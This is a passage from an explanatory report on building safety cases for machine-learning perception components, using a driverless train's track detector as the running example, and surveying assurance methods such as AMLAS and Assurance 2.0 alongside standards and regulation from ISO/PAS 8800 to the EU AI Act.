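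Premise 2 can be false even if every row of the table passes, because splitting a concern into goals can lose part of it. Schnitzer and colleagues consider this a typical problem of top-down arguments. They deliberately leave the details of the splitting to each project, and they don't claim that the metrics in their train study are enough to show that a concern is absent. In an invented example, the detector scores 0.85 in low light, 0.83 with droplets on the lens and 0.84 in fog, against a required minimum of 0.80. It passes all three tests but might score 0.50 on a foggy evening with a wet lens, a combination the team missed by splitting "lack of robustness" into single conditions.

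Nothing in the table supports premise 3. Some limits are percentages of labels and others are differences in mIoU or numbers of experts, so they can't be added together. Even with a common unit, many small risks can add up to a large one. Suppose, again with invented figures, that there are 20 concerns and the experts accept each one if it causes at most 1 miss in 50,000 encounters with a person on the track. Together they could cause 20 misses in 50,000 encounters, which is four times the limit of 1 in 10,000 in the earlier example. LAISC doesn't estimate the probability of harm, so support for premise 3 has to come from elsewhere.

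### Where the concerns fit in the argument

The safety case therefore needs a second argument that starts from the hazard and uses the limit on misses per encounter. Testing the detector against that limit estimates the risk without assuming that the list of concerns is complete.

But a good test result is worth little if the simulator is unrealistic, if the test scenes also appeared in training, or if the line has changed since. These are familiar entries on the published lists. Many concerns are therefore most useful as reasons to trust the step from the test result to the claim about the train in service. Schnitzer and colleagues left the use of GSN with their method to future work, but part of a diagram for the track detector might look like this, again with invented figures:

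- **Top goal:** The track detector causes a miss in at most 1 of 10,000 encounters.
- **Context:** The ODD for this line, and the exact version of the network.
- **Strategy:** Argue from test encounters, then from their similarity to encounters in service.
- **Goal A:** The detector stays within the limit in the test encounters.
  - **Solution:** A report on 47,000 encounters with one failure.
- **Goal B:** The test encounters resemble those on the line.
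  - **Solution:** Comparisons of real and synthetic images (VR2.1 and VR2.2).
  - **Solution:** Records of trespassing, and footage from every season.
  - **Assumption:** The simulator is as realistic for people lying on the track as for actors standing at a test site.
- **Goal C:** The result stays valid in service.
  - **Solution:** Drift tests, and a rule that any change to the network requires new tests.
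- **Goal D:** The developers have found and reduced the known causes of failure.
  - **Solution:** The rest of the LAISC table.

Goal D contains concerns such as wrong training labels and poor design choices. If the detector does well in the test encounters, the quality of the training masks matters less. These rows still provide some support for the safety case in conditions that few of the encounters cover, and they help developers find problems before running an expensive test.

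If the team has no evidence for a goal yet, it can mark the goal as undeveloped in GSN. This is much better than citing whatever report is available, because a reviewer can see what is missing.

### AMLAS and other argument structures

A team can also organise its argument by the stages of development, as in the University of York's method, Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS). *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes its six stages: setting the scope, writing the machine-learning requirements, managing the data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. Each stage has a GSN pattern, which is an argument with blanks for the system's details. The completed patterns form the safety case for the component.

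Their example is a car's stop-sign detector. They derive three safety requirements from an analysis of the whole car. The detector must find the stop sign in 95% of frames that contain one within 80 m, report nonexistent signs in fewer than 1% of frames, and place signs within 1.2 m of their true position. They then turn these into a requirement on mean average precision, a common metric for object detectors that combines missed signs, false detections and position errors. It must be at least 0.90, including with various amounts of rain, fog, glare and damage to the sign.

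AMLAS therefore traces the metric back to a hazard, which the LAISC table does not do. The translation can still go wrong. If the 95% is an average over all signs, a detector could meet the requirement while always missing the same 5% of signs, and the car would drive straight past them. Paterson and colleagues want developers to show that a score of 0.90 satisfies the three safety requirements, and they list the choice of precise metrics as an open question.

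Schnitzer and colleagues point out that AMLAS assumes no particular strengths or weaknesses of AI. This makes it widely applicable but less helpful for finding problems. In the data stage, a team checks whether the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. A list of concerns adds specific warnings that this stage lacks, such as that a simulator's fog may be too easy or that a network's confidence may stay high on unfamiliar images. The two methods work well together, with AMLAS providing the structure and the list providing questions to ask at each stage.

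Neither method can make up for a poor analysis of the whole system. The first AMLAS pattern includes the assumption that this analysis has identified the right safety requirements, and Paterson and colleagues say that AMLAS has to be combined with guidance on the wider system. They mention an AI system that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer, where the original analysis missed a hazard that came up during deployment. The software could correctly classify a sample as positive but mark too little of the tissue on its map.

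Completed safety cases can also become unwieldy. Borg and colleagues used AMLAS to argue that a pedestrian emergency brake with a very restricted operational design domain is safe. Zeller and Schnitzer call the resulting argument "huge" and say it is unclear whether it is complete and detailed enough.

Other groups have proposed argument structures that start from weaknesses or from uncertainty. Schwalbe, Knie and colleagues, whose four insufficiencies came up earlier, refine safety requirements step by step to argue that the risk from functional insufficiencies is low enough. Their structure is the closest of these to LAISC. Zeller and Schnitzer think parts of Schwalbe and Knie's structure would also work for a train, though railway certification has different requirements. Burton and Herd structure an argument for functions that use supervised learning and examine how uncertainty affects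 confidence in that argument.

Dong and colleagues come closest to supplying premise 3. They combine a HAZOP with fault trees to estimate the probabilities of failures involving the machine-learning component. Bloomfield and Rushby think this work meets many of their standards, but much of its evidence comes from statistical models of reliability, and they also want checks while the system runs. Paterson and colleagues object that neither Dong's group nor Burton and Herd explain how to connect the argument to model development.

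### Defeaters and Assurance 2.0

It is more useful for a reviewer to search a safety case for defeaters, which are stated reasons why part of the case may be wrong, than for support, which the developers have already supplied. A defeater can challenge a claim ("the line gets deeper snow than the ODD allows"), a piece of evidence ("two inspectors checked masks they had drawn themselves") or an inference ("similar scores don't show that the simulator is realistic"). Defeaters of an inference are easy to overlook because the evidence itself may be accurate.

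In eliminative argumentation, confidence in a claim grows as people raise defeaters, or reasons to doubt it, and the developers eliminate them. After three successful fog tests, the team would ask what could have made all three misleading, such as a fog simulator also used in training, rather than simply run a fourth. But the number of eliminated defeaters is a poor measure of safety. A case with ten defeaters, all answered, may look safer than one with thirty, two of them still open, only because its reviewers were less determined.

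Bloomfield and Rushby built this approach into a framework called Assurance 2.0. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) lists the five kinds of step it allows. An author can make an abstract claim more concrete, substitute an equivalent or more useful claim, decompose a claim into smaller ones, calculate a result, or bring in evidence. Side claims justify these steps and give reviewers definite statements to challenge. For example, when the track detector's team splits "inaccurate labels" into three goals, the side claim would be that the three goals together cover the concern.

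In Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby want a case to be indefeasible, meaning that no credible new information would change the verdict. This generally requires a deductive argument, in which the conclusion must be true if the premises are. Authors have to record any exceptions as residual doubts and show that the risk from them is negligible. The evidence must also establish something useful to the argument, such as "at most 1% of the masks include the gravel", and not only report what people did, as "inspectors reviewed 10% of the masks" does.

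Philip Koopman argues that a safety case for a self-driving car can't be deductive, because nobody can fully predict the open world it drives in. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that the case can be deductive even if some of its elements are not fully characterised, and that making it so forces people to consider weak points they might otherwise miss. The track detector's team could make its argument deductive by adding the premise that no unlisted concern matters. Adding the premise wouldn't make it more likely to be true, but it would let a reviewer ask what the train will do if the premise is false. The case would still fail by Bloomfield and Rushby's own standard, because nobody can show that the risk from unlisted concerns is negligible.

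Chen and colleagues think Assurance 2.0 needs a standard way of dividing up a case so that authors cover everything relevant. They divide the work on a self-driving car into requirements, verification and validation, and the time after deployment, then subdivide each phase. At each step they consider people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and the environment, six categories from quality control in manufacturing. These categories are a good source of questions, much like the guide words of a HAZOP. But they aim for a complete set of arguments, which is too ambitious, because a team can fill in every category and still overlook something such as rails painted white.

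### Three defeaters for the track detector

One possible defeater, or reason to doubt the safety case, is that the network on the train differs from the one that was tested. Paterson and colleagues explain that developers often train a network with one software library, then convert it to run with a lighter library on the vehicle's computer. The conversion stores the parameters less precisely, which may make the network perform worse. The team can answer this defeater completely by repeating the tests on the train's own computer and recording exactly which parameters it used, but the answer holds only until someone updates the software.

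The search for unknown weaknesses may have found nothing because it was a poor search. To check this, the team can plant faults in copies of the detector and count how many the search finds. If it finds 17 of 20, to use invented numbers, that is good evidence that it finds most faults of this kind. But the test can't show how the search would cope with a fault that nobody would think of planting, and the safety case should record this remaining doubt.

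**"A real person lying across the rails may disrupt the mask in ways that a simulated one doesn't."** The developers could film clothed dummies on a closed stretch of track at different times of day and rebuild the same scenes in the simulator. If the masks differ, the simulator needs work. Even if they agree, a few hundred comparisons with dummies are far too few to support a limit of 1 in 10,000. Zeller and Schnitzer report that safe.trAIn could not demonstrate that it had dealt with the gap between synthetic and real data, and they knew of no publication that had done so sufficiently. This defeater stands for now, so the team has to make a weaker claim about the detector or find a safeguard that doesn't depend on the mask.

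### Relying on conventional safeguards

Bloomfield and Rushby would choose the safeguard. They describe a spectrum with two approaches at its ends. In the "trustworthiness" approach, engineers try to assure the learned component itself through careful training and examination. Most work on AI safety concerns takes this approach. In the "dependability" approach, engineers trust that component as little as possible and rest the safety case mainly on the conventional safeguards around it, called guards, which they can understand thoroughly.

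Conventional safeguards work well for an AI-controlled drone that has to stay within a certain area. A navigation system can detect when the drone is about to leave, and a guidance system can turn it back, whatever the AI outputs. Nuclear power stations use several layers. The normal control system runs the plant efficiently, a second system keeps it within a safe range, and a third shuts it down if the others fail. The shutdown system provides the real assurance of safety, while the second layer makes expensive shutdowns less frequent.

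But a guard also needs information about its surroundings. In 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, so it never correctly predicted her path. A guard that relied on the same perception software would have had the same problem. Bloomfield and Rushby admit that guards for many systems are difficult to build without using machine learning for perception.

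The track detector is an unusually good candidate for a conventional guard, because a train can't leave its rails. A surveyed map, the train's position and the signalling system's record of the points should be enough to work out where the track ahead lies. A conventional program could compare the result with the mask and slow the train if a stretch of track were missing from the mask. The guard would need its own evidence about errors in position, outdated maps and the camera's alignment, but engineers know how to produce that. The guard would also largely answer the defeater about people lying on the rails, at least as far as the mask is concerned.

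It wouldn't help the train detect the person, who isn't on any map. A conventional guard for obstacles might use lidar and brake for any solid object ahead, but it would have to do this from 700 m away without stopping the train for every branch or fox. Bloomfield and Rushby recognise that such guards can be crude, and suggest putting a second AI-based layer in front of them. In their example, a self-driving car detects a cardboard box on the road. The main system plans to drive over it and the emergency backup would brake hard, but the middle layer has already changed lanes. A train can't steer around an obstacle, so a middle layer could only slow it down earlier.

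They also suggest changing how a system operates so that a simple guard becomes possible, for instance by giving a driverless shuttle bus its own isolated track. A railway could fence its line and replace its level crossings with bridges. That may be the safest solution, but it would be expensive on a quiet regional line.

Someone who favours the concern-based approach can therefore reply that, where no conventional guard sees well enough, the learned component still has to be assured somehow. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that both approaches are needed. A guard can greatly reduce how much the developers have to prove. Suppose the map-based guard catches 90% of the track detector's misses. The detector may then cause a miss in 1 of 1,000 encounters instead of 1 of 10,000, and the developers need about 3,000 failure-free trials instead of 30,000. (The 90% is invented.)

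### What the projects found

The safe.trAIn project ran from 2022 to 2024 with 17 partners. They created an example safety case for the driverless regional train, limited to certain functions and AI-specific aspects, and had it assessed. In their account of the lessons, Zeller and Schnitzer go through 22 concerns about the obstacle detector. They exclude one, concept drift, as irrelevant. For 17 they name methods that could produce the evidence. For the other four, the project could not demonstrate that it had dealt with the concern:

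| Concern | What was missing |
|---|---|
| Problems with synthetic data | Evidence that the gap to real data was small enough; the project had only a theoretical argument |
| Unreliability in corner cases | Methods for finding the corner cases in the ODD, and reliable detection of unfamiliar scenes in operation |
| Uncertainty | Everything; the project did not work on this |
| Data drift | Application to the train; suitable methods existed in the literature |

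These four of the 22 largely determine whether test results will hold in service. Without them, a team has little support for goals B and C in the diagram above.

For the other 17 concerns, Zeller and Schnitzer name suitable methods, such as robustness tests for lack of robustness and tests on the train's own hardware for hardware problems. For problems with operational data, they suggest a test track or "shadow mode", in which the AI runs during normal journeys without controlling the train. But they report no scores or thresholds, and they don't say what the assessors concluded. Their paper is useful because it shows that a team can plan evidence for most of the list, but it doesn't show that the detector would have passed.

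They also found that a software pipeline can produce much of the evidence automatically, which matters for a network that developers will retrain many times. Other evidence still requires human work. For example, experts have to interpret the three-dimensional histograms that one of the project's data-quality tools produces.

KI Absicherung, a German project on safe AI for automated driving, contributed to the argument behind LAISC. Zeller and Schnitzer cite a 2022 chapter by Burton and colleagues as the description of the project. Schnitzer and colleagues cite the same chapter for the idea that a systematic analysis of AI-specific insufficiencies can serve as evidence in a safety case. They treat this analysis as one crucial category of evidence among others, which is a more modest role than it has in the four-line argument and easier to defend.

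In *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) examined a neural network that estimates how much charge an electric car's battery has left. A wrong estimate may lead the car to overcharge the battery, which can cause overheating and, in extreme cases, thermal runaway. They proposed a conventional monitor that uses voltage and temperature to block dangerous estimates. They assigned each standard safety measure for sensors to either the monitor or the network, and derived three "AI concerns" for the network. These concerns are tasks, such as coping with out-of-range signals, whereas the published lists contain underlying weaknesses.

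The researchers ran an experiment for one of the three. The network receives voltage, current and temperature as 64-bit numbers, and the researchers forced one bit at a time to stay at 0 or 1. Changing a single bit can turn 0.4 into 1.6. Faults in the voltage disturbed the estimates most and faults in the temperature least. Bits stuck at 0 changed the temperature data more than the other inputs, but these temperature faults affected the estimates less. An engineer therefore can't judge how dangerous a fault is just from how much it changes the input.

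The experiment leaves the main safety question open. Skoglund and colleagues think that underestimates are the most dangerous errors, but they measured only the size of errors, not their direction. Their data came from discharging batteries, although overcharging happens during charging. They believe the results are illustrative for charging too. They left testing the monitor's effectiveness to future work. In their design, the monitor and the network share input signals, so a stuck voltage reading might cause errors in both.

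None of the three projects tested whether people can use this kind of argument to distinguish a safe system from an unsafe one. They didn't put a system into regular service based on its safety case and then compare the failures that followed with the list of concerns. They also didn't plant a few serious flaws in a safety case and give it to several assessors to see how many each would find. The second experiment would need only some willing assessors and a finished safety case, which safe.trAIn had already produced.

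## What standards and regulators ask for

No standard or law specifies which AI safety concerns the developers of the track detector must cover in their safety case. Car makers have the most detailed guidance. Thomas and Conrad expect railways to adapt methods from the car and aviation industries in the coming years.

### Road vehicles: ISO/PAS 8800

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), usually called ISO/PAS 8800, extends the two existing car standards to AI. It adapts ISO 26262's rules on faults and builds on ISO 21448 for functional insufficiencies. It also covers systems outside the scope of ISO 21448, such as an engine controller that uses AI to improve performance.

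A single AI system can fall under more than one standard. Skoglund and colleagues explain that ISO/PAS 8800 covers the AI system as a whole and the trained model inside it, while ISO 26262 covers the ordinary program that prepares the model's input. If the track detector were in a car, ISO 26262 would apply to a bug in the code that resizes the camera image, and ISO/PAS 8800 would apply to a network that can't find rails in fog.

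ISO offers a causal model with classes of root causes, from which developers derive requirements and measures, and an annex on the safety-related properties of AI systems. It doesn't prescribe detailed requirements that would make the remaining risk acceptably low, which it considers impossible because the applications vary too much and the technology changes too quickly. Pavlitska and colleagues found the properties in the annex too broad for perception, so a team working on a camera network would still need a more specific list of concerns.

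The life cycle begins when the vehicle's engineers assign safety requirements to the AI system. The AI developers refine these, choose metrics and thresholds, specify and check the data, test the system and plan how to monitor it. If a test reveals an error, they estimate its effect on safety and look for its root cause, which may be in the requirements, the data or the model.

They can also send a requirement back. For example, if they can't find enough suitable data to show that the system works in snow, the vehicle's engineers can restrict the operating conditions or add a different kind of sensor, according to Skoglund and colleagues. LAISC has no similar step.

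ISO also expects a structured assurance argument for each project. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) describes this argumentation as continuing throughout the system's life. The argument can combine numerical targets with qualitative reasoning, and developers have to re-evaluate it periodically once the vehicles are on the road.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 leaves to others

ISO leaves hazard and risk analysis to the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that this assumes someone has already converted the tolerable risk for the vehicle into error rates for the AI component. It argues that nobody has done this for level 3 systems, in which the car drives itself under certain conditions and a person takes over on request. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) also identifies this conversion as a precondition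 of the AI life cycle. A team could therefore follow the whole ISO document and still have a threshold, such as an mIoU of 0.85, that nobody has connected to accident risk.

Engineers may also leave some AI components out of the analysis. ISO 26262 rates a hazard by how severe the injuries could be, how often the situation occurs and how well people can control it. The lowest rating is "quality management" (QM), for which ordinary quality procedures are enough. In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) warn that people mistake this rating for proof that a component can't be dangerous.

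Their example is a car that lets the driver take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. If the perception software wrongly classifies a road as suitable, the driver may let go where they still need to steer. The researchers rated unintended activation as QM under ISO 26262 because the driver remains responsible for the car. When they analysed the same function under ISO 21448, they found a hazard that could cause severe injuries.

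The warning is reasonable, because the QM rating is about faults and a network can make this mistake without a fault. But the example doesn't show how large the danger is, since Abbaspour and colleagues assume that the remaining risk exceeds the acceptable limit. A team should still apply its list of concerns to AI components rated QM, or it might never examine the software that decides whether the car is on a suitable road.

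*I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) examines two other problems with language models in cars. A model may not act in line with human values, which is the problem of value alignment, and slow responses could delay steering. The paper finds that ISO/PAS 8800 has only a few short sections on alignment and that existing solutions to both problems are incomplete.

ISO/PAS 8800 is voluntary unless a contract or a regulator requires it. ISO has marked it for revision, and on 7 October 2026 registered the first two parts of a full international standard. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* (2026) will define terms and concepts. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* (2026) will contain general requirements for any kind of AI, which later parts can refine for particular methods such as machine learning. Registration is only the start of the work, so car makers will probably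 have to rely on ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, for some time.

### General functional safety: TR 5469 and TS 22440

Many industries base their safety rules on IEC 61508. KAN, a German commission that represents occupational safety in standardisation, said in *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety* that IEC 61508 contained no usable information on AI and that its revision would not add any.

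ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, was meant to fill this gap. It distinguishes three uses of AI: carrying out a safety function, controlling equipment that a conventional safety function keeps safe, and helping engineers develop a safety function. The track detector is an example of the first use, and adding the map-based guard described earlier would introduce the second.

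TR 5469 also sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are sufficient for Class I. They are not sufficient for Class II, but engineers can still identify the properties the system needs and methods for achieving them, which they can't do for Class III. A list of concerns is most useful for Class II, because it can help engineers identify those properties. But putting the track detector in Class II assumes that suitable methods exist, and the safe.trAIn project couldn't show that they do for synthetic data or corner cases.

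TR 5469 is a technical report and contains no requirements, so nobody can formally comply with it. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted it unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), so the Indian version has no requirements either.

The TS 22440 series is intended to supply the requirements. In the proposal for the series, BSI, the British standards body, says it is needed because the general safety standards don't cover AI comprehensively, which makes AI hard for industries to adopt. Part 1 will set requirements for properties, risk factors, processes, methods and architectures. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) says engineers should use Part 1 together with the relevant functional-safety standards. BSI's *Artificial intelligence* describes Part 2 as guidance on the same subjects.

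ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* (2026) will contain worked examples. Voting and comments on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026. A committee draft is an early version, so a project that cites it now may have to revise its safety case later.

### Railways

EN 50716, the European standard for railway software, mentions AI, but Thomas and Conrad point out that it gives no guidance on when railways may use AI or how to implement and certify it.

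The EU's Implementing Regulation 402/2013 sets binding rules for how railways assess safety-relevant changes. It requires a competent team to identify the reasonably foreseeable hazards of the whole system and record them in a hazard log, but it doesn't require a list of AI safety concerns. For every hazard whose risk isn't negligible, the team must justify accepting the risk by following a recognised code of practice, comparing the system with a similar one, or estimating the risk explicitly.

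The driverless train requires explicit risk estimation because no code of practice exists for safety-critical machine learning and driverless metros are not similar enough to use for comparison. Thomas and Conrad cite a study that used this approach to set targets for automated driving functions. The targets ranged from safety integrity level (SIL) 1, the lowest of four, to SIL 3 in exceptional cases.

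Deutsche Bahn has used AI concerns within this process. *Safety Considerations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Train Maintenance* (Walter and Hegemann, 2024) describes a robot that photographs the undersides of trains so software can look for damage such as torn cables. The company commissioned a search for suitable rules in the car, medical, aviation and rail sectors, which found none comprehensive enough.

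Deutsche Bahn sorted the AI-related hazards in its log into 12 clusters, including labelling, synthetic data, image quality and monitoring. For each cluster, it drew a GSN tree that ends in safety measures. The robot's supplier has to show that it has carried out these measures. For the conventional software, Deutsche Bahn chose EN 50716, although the robot is neither a signalling system nor part of a train. The supplier has to meet every mandatory requirement and explain any "highly recommended" one it doesn't follow, and an independent assessor checks the result.

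This shows a railway can fit a list of AI concerns into the existing law. But Deutsche Bahn chose the list's contents itself and hasn't published the full trees, so outsiders can't check them for gaps. Walter and Hegemann call their requirements a minimum set and don't report whether an assessor accepted them.

### Aviation and nuclear power

In 2024, EASA published guidance for machine learning that assists people or works alongside them. The guidance sets objectives for each stage of development, including those mentioned earlier on complete and representative data. It isn't binding, but in November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on formal specifications for trustworthy AI.

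The industry's process standard, ED-324/ARP6983, is meant to help developers obtain certification for aeronautical products that contain AI. Publication was planned for no later than the end of 2024, but Thomas and Conrad found that the standard was still unpublished in January 2025.

They also mention an alternative to a long list of objectives. In the "overarching properties" approach, described by Michael Holloway of NASA, developers argue that a system has three properties. With the earlier examples of the track detector, they work as follows:

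- **Intent:** the specified behaviour is what people want. A specification that leaves out overgrown rails fails this test.
- **Correctness:** the system does what the specification requires. A detector that misses rails in fog fails.
- **Innocuity:** anything else the system does is harmless. A detector that marks pipes as track may fail.

These properties are a good check on whether an argument has left out something basic, but a team would still need a list or a search to think of overgrown rails or pipes.

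UK nuclear engineers normally justify a computer system by showing that its developers followed good practice at every stage and by having independent people assess the finished system. In its March 2026 report for the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), Adelard expects the same approach for AI but finds problems with both parts.

Good practice for developing AI is unsettled and may soon be out of date. Following it also gives less assurance than it does for ordinary software, where each stage of development can catch faults from the one before. Independent assessors can check the supporting code for errors, but they can usually only test the trained model as a black box. Since a network may behave unexpectedly on an input between two others it handles correctly, Adelard thinks testing alone is very unlikely to give enough confidence.

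Because AI components lack a complete specification, a regulator can't reasonably demand a complete list of their possible failures. Adelard's report, which advises the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) but doesn't bind nuclear operators, recommends examining whether the wider system can tolerate the AI's mistakes. Adding a human supervisor mainly provides someone to blame unless that person can recognise a failure and bring the system to a safe state in time.

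### The European Union's AI Act

Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to manage risks throughout each system's life. They must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, take measures against them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. They must also test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set in advance.

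The Act contains no list of AI safety concerns, but published lists may affect what counts as reasonably foreseeable. Data poisoning, for example, is on the 2023 list by Schnitzer and colleagues, so a provider would find it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen it.

According to Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues (2026) in *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation*, the manufacturer of a safety component for industrial machines would need approval from a notified body, an independent organisation authorised by a national authority. The body examines the technical documentation and can ask for access to the data sets and the model. The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, also requires third-party assessment of safety components that use machine learning. Locherer and colleagues warn that there may be too few notified bodies, and that these bodies have no accepted,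 systematic method for assessing such components.

Trains, cars and aircraft are in a separate part of the Act's first annex, so Article 9 doesn't apply to them directly, but the EU has to take its requirements into account when writing new rules under each sector's laws. Walter and Hegemann reported in 2024 that it was still unsettled whether Deutsche Bahn's inspection robot was a high-risk system. They thought the Act lacked the technical detail they needed, and found that their hazard log already covered its requirements for high-risk systems.

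The high-risk duties are not yet in force. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law of July 2026 moved their start to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws.

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are working on standards to support the EU AI Act and a checklist for AI risk management. Under the Act, the EU presumes that a manufacturer complies if it follows a harmonised standard whose reference has been published in the EU's Official Journal. Completing the checklist would not give a manufacturer this presumption unless the checklist gained the same status.

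### The dispute over checklists

Supporters of checklists argue that they make omissions visible. The list of concerns in the safe.trAIn project had an entry for uncertainty, so Zeller and Schnitzer had to report that the project had done no work on it. A free-form argument might have left the subject out. An assessor can also compare two suppliers more easily if both have answered the same questions. The IET, a British engineering institution, similarly organises its guidance on AI in functional safety around ten "pillars" that highlight the risks.

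Critics reply that a team can meet every requirement without making the system safe. Locherer and colleagues think that checking off long lists of requirements is not enough for AI, and that developers should argue why the chosen technology is good enough for its particular use. Their criticism applies to LAISC's requirement to review a share of the labels, because a team can meet it whatever the review finds.

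The evidence on checklists is better in surgery than in AI. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) studied eight hospitals that introduced a short checklist for operations. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) studied 101 hospitals in Ontario, which required hospitals to report publicly how often they used such checklists. Deaths fell only from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could have been due to chance.

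Staff in Ontario may have ticked the boxes without changing what they did, or the hospitals may already have been taking most of the precautions. An AI list leaves more room for superficial answers, because the team has to decide what "lack of robustness" means for its own system, while a surgical list reminds the team of familiar steps.

Requiring a written argument doesn't prevent box-ticking either. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who wrote the safety case had already assumed the aircraft was safe and treated the work as a paperwork exercise, so they missed the design flaws behind the fire.

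The American standard for autonomous vehicles, UL 4600, requires a safety case and supplies long lists of things to consider. Developers can leave out many of these items only if they justify doing so. This keeps the main advantage of a checklist, but an assessor still has to judge whether the reasons are good.

Locherer and colleagues propose checking the claims in the safety case after the system enters service. For example, the developers of a person detector might claim that it never misses someone in five successive frames. If it ever does, the claim has failed, and the developers have to find the cause and update the system. The operator needs another way to find out that the detector missed a person, such as a second sensor or someone reviewing the recordings.
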